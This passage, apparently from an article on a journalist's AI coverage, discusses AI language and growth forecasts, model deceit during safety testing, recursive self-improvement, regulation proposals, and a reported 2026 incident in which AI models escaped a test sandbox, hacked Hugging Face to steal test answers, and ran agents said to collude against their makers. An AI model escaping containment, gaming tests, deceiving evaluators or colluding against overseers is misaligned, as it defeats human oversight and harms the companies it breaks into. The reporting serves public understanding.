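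Ugwuanyi also objects to how Hern framed the story. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African workers had passed on their English, because "If AI-ese sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI-ese." Ugwuanyi takes this to mean that Hern thinks AI should not sound African, and argues that the phrase reproduces the hierarchy Hern is criticising. A more natural reading is that the workers suffer the indignity, because companies pay them badly and their own writing then looks like a machine's. The factual objection is stronger, because Hern told readers without good evidence that "delve" is distinctively African, and so may have strengthened the association he deplored.

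Whatever its origin, that association affects people who write formal English. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay quoted the therapist Dedoyin Ajayi, who said a correspondent would have suspected ChatGPT of writing a message because it contained an unfamiliar word. Another Nigerian, Farida Adamu, had simplified the prose in a thesis so an AI detector would stop flagging it.

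## Catastrophic risk and regulation in his work at The Economist

Since joining The Economist, Hern has discussed the dangers of AI in podcasts and filmed interviews, where he appears under his own name. These are mainly about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes very large harm, either through misuse or through its own behaviour. The published descriptions of these broadcasts name the guests and set out the questions but don't quote Hern, so they are good evidence of what he covered and whom he talked to but weak evidence of what he thinks.

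### General intelligence, jobs and 30% growth

One of the longest broadcasts is *The ultimate A.I. explainer*, a 65-minute episode of the British politics podcast Oh God, What Now?, released on 5 August 2025. Its description listed three topics: how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, which jobs it would wipe out, and what would happen if "the promised turbo-growth of 30% a year" arrived. AGI means a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can. The growth figure comes from the programme's description and is not necessarily Hern's forecast.

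Growth of 30% a year would be unlike anything in economic history. An economy growing at 2% doubles in 35 years. At 30% it doubles in about two years and eight months, and after ten years it is almost 14 times its original size.

The argument for such growth is that if AI could do nearly every job, the supply of labour would no longer depend on the number of people. Companies could buy more computers and robots, and use the extra output to buy still more. In the simplest version, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy grows at a rate of *sa* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *a* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of the machines that wears out each year. If *s* is 25%, *d* is 5% and *a* is one-third, growth is a little over 3%. For growth to reach 30% with the same *s* and *d*, *a* would have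 to be 1.4, so a machine would have to produce output worth its cost in under nine months. That is easier to imagine for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, than for power stations or anything else that takes years to build.

In this model, human work no longer limits output, and most income goes to whoever owns the machines. The answer to the programme's last question, whether AI would bring "fully automated luxury capitalism or a sci-fi dystopia", therefore depends at least as much on ownership and taxation as on the technology.

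### Misuse, deceit and self-improvement

In March 2026 Hern was a guest on *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*, an episode of Babbage, The Economist's science and technology podcast. The other guests were Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AISI, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. Alok Jha, The Economist's science and technology editor, hosted the episode.

The Economist introduced the episode with a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Economist's description called the implications alarming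 and said AI development appeared to be putting speed ahead of safety. The dispute alone doesn't establish that, because it was about who decides how a customer may use a model, not how quickly developers build models or how well they test them. But it shows that a developer can be heavily penalized for insisting on limits, which gives its competitors a reason not to insist on them.

The episode covered the dangers of misuse, in which a model enables someone to cause destruction, and deceit by the models themselves. Deceit is a particular problem for a body like AISI. To find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, a tester asks it to and watches what it does. If the model recognises the test and behaves better during it, or hides an ability, the tester learns little about what it will do afterwards. Better safeguards can reduce misuse, but deceit makes it hard to know whether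 the safeguards work.

The Economist linked its statement that evidence of deceit was building to an unsigned article of 19 February. The article's web address describes Britain as the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector, which presumably refers to AISI. If so, the evidence and two of the three guests came from the same institution. AISI tests the models directly, so it is well placed to know, but The Economist listed no outside guest who might have challenged its methods.

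The Economist also linked to a leader and a briefing, both unsigned and published on 5 March. The briefing's web address reads "an AI disaster is getting ever closer". The paper's wording there is more definite than the podcast's title, which includes "could be", or its description, which ends with the question "Is a catastrophe imminent?"

In June Hern discussed another route to catastrophe with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. The Economist's *What happens when AI builds itself?* is about recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one, with no people to slow the process down. The Economist suggested this might be only a couple of years away.

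The speed of such a process depends on whether each model shortens the work on the next. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into 24 months. If research gets harder as quickly as the models improve, every generation takes 12 months and the process doesn't speed up. Computing power could also limit the pace, because even if a model could design its successor in a day, training would still have to wait for hardware.

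People inside the industry take the possibility seriously. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes an open letter of 28 July signed by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies. They warned that some companies might be close to automating AI research entirely, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

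### The attack on Hugging Face

By the time of that letter, AI escaping human control was no longer only theoretical. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. Without being told to, the models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

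Hern and his colleague Nikita Ostrovsky took part in *OpenAI’s alarming escape*, The Economist's Babbage episode about the attack, with Andrea Miotti, the chief executive of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The episode's description is undated, but it mentions that OpenAI had "now revealed" that its models had targeted other companies. OpenAI revealed this on 28 July, so the episode came out then or soon afterwards.

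Hern probably presented this episode. The Economist usually lists Jha, the regular host, last among the guests and hosts. Jha is missing from this episode's list, and Hern is last, as he is for episodes on air-conditioning, a narcolepsy drug and red-light therapy. Presenters mainly ask questions, so even a full recording might contain less of Hern's opinion than the March episode, where he was a guest.

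The Economist called the attack on Hugging Face the "first ever fully autonomous AI hack". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, more cautiously called it "possibly the first of its kind". His caution was sensible, because the attack may have been only the first that anybody noticed. After OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever got out unnoticed. It found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety.

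OpenAI was also more specific about the other companies, saying that the models had used accounts on four other online services during the attack, two of which they only read, and had entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. "Targeted other companies" is a fair summary, but it could easily lead a listener to imagine several attacks of the same size.

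It is harder to judge how much the attack reveals about catastrophic risk. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain these ones. The Center for AI Safety regards the attack as evidence of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued a goal in a way their developers did not want. But OpenAI had instructed the models to attempt difficult attacks and had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that such environments are "notoriously insecure".

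Khlaaf's criticism makes the escape less impressive, but it doesn't explain why the models searched for someone else's data. The missing safeguards explain why the models did not refuse to hack, but not why they cheated on the test. The attack is strong evidence that current models can break into a real company without help, but weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

Hern returned to the subject in *Anatomy of an AI attack*, a later Economist episode with Ostrovsky and Jha. By then an investigation had found that the models were running hundreds of agents, which, in The Economist's words, "colluded against their makers". Developers often build agents to divide up a task and share their results, but agents that cooperate against the people supervising them are much more worrying. Such cooperation would also make OpenAI's first account, in which the models were "hyperfocused"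 on a narrow goal, look incomplete.

The Economist also listed "AI self-exfiltration" among the topics. The term usually means a model copying its own parameters to a computer its developer doesn't control. In July, OpenAI described models that reached the internet and used other people's systems, but it didn't describe any that had copied their parameters in this way.

### Hassabis's proposal for a watchdog

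OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone about the attack. Booth (2026) explained in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that laws in California and New York require large developers to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or badly injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the attack, and that the final text was weaker after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

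In its description of *OpenAI's alarming escape*, The Economist directed listeners to Hern's "exclusive conversation" about AI regulation with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. They probably discussed *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan that Hassabis published in July 2026. Axios gives the details of the plan in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which is based on a separate interview.

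Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for it. Independent members would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

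The case for a standing system had grown stronger in June, when the American government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. With no established procedure to follow, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hern's episode with Tegmark covered the ban on one of the models, Fable 5. Hassabis told Axios that the freeze was "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

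The obvious worry about Hassabis's version is that the companies would be paying their own inspector. Gabriel Weil has criticised similar proposals for developers to hire private organisations to verify their safety practices, arguing that this would encourage lenient grading. Hassabis's plan is less vulnerable to this problem because there would be only one body, so companies could not shop around for an easier one. A majority-independent board would also help, but the body would still depend on the industry for its money and probably for many of its experts.

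A larger weakness is that the tests would take place shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the more capable of the models involved, a prototype. A check in the last 30 days before release would have come too late for GPT-5.6 Sol if it had escaped earlier in its development, and would never have covered the prototype. Booth noted that no law governed the security of models that companies use internally. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced by the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closer to addressing this gap. It would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

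Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty. Hassabis warned that within 18 months such models could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, beyond any government's control. The body he proposed could keep a foreign model off the American market, but it could not stop a developer abroad from publishing the weights, or recall them afterwards. Hern had already covered part of this problem in 2025, when The Economist broadcast an extended interview with him about China's AI companies. The interview came more than six months after the breakthrough of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

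Hassabis has been open about the pressures on his own company. At an event co-hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading developers and called for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with them. He also said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. These remarks explain why he wants rules that bind his competitors as well as Google. But he would also help shape those rules, and his company could easily afford to comply with them.

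Hern may well have conducted another interview with Hassabis, filmed for The Economist's video series Inside Tech, as he has done other interviews for the series. Its web address reads "Demis Hassabis fears AI and is building it anyway". In April, The Economist's *Inside the mind of Demis Hassabis*, a podcast with his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, recommended the then-recent interview, but the podcast's description doesn't name the interviewer.

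### Mensch and LeCun

Hassabis and Amodei both expect a few companies to build extremely powerful systems, and disagree mainly about who should supervise them. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, rejects the idea that AI is a winner-takes-all race. Hern interviewed Mensch for Inside Tech, and The Economist used the interview in a Babbage episode on how Europe could compete. Mistral is betting that smaller open-weight models, which customers can adapt to their own needs, will be more valuable than a single superintelligence. Mensch also thinks companies should build and run AI close to the people who use it.

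If Mensch is right, one cause of the race to the bottom weakens, because a company that expects to share the market has less reason to cut corners to be first. Mensch has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but so do the executives who say that only the largest models matter. His position still does nothing to solve Hassabis's problem with open weights, because a smaller model can be dangerous and users can remove its safeguards. Hassabis's watchdog might also overlook such a model, since it would test only frontier models and would keep updating the standard for what counts as one. If that standard rose with the best models, an open model a year behind them could have serious hacking skills and never be tested.

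Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now chairs AMI Labs, has argued for years that large language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. In early 2026 he appeared with Hern on *Can "world models" fix AI's blind spots?*, which also featured researchers and executives from Google DeepMind and Runway AI. The Economist wrote in its description that large language models have an incomplete understanding of physical reality. A world model is meant to fill that gap by learning to predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions, so a robot could compare the likely results of several movements before making one. LeCun favours systems that predict a simplified representation of what comes next instead of every detail of the image.

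LeCun's argument is more relevant to Hern's 2025 discussion of AGI than to the dangers Hern covered a year later. Growth of 30% a year would require machines that can build and repair things, and a poor grasp of physics would hold them back. Breaking into a company's computers takes persistence and skill with code and text, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had enough of each.
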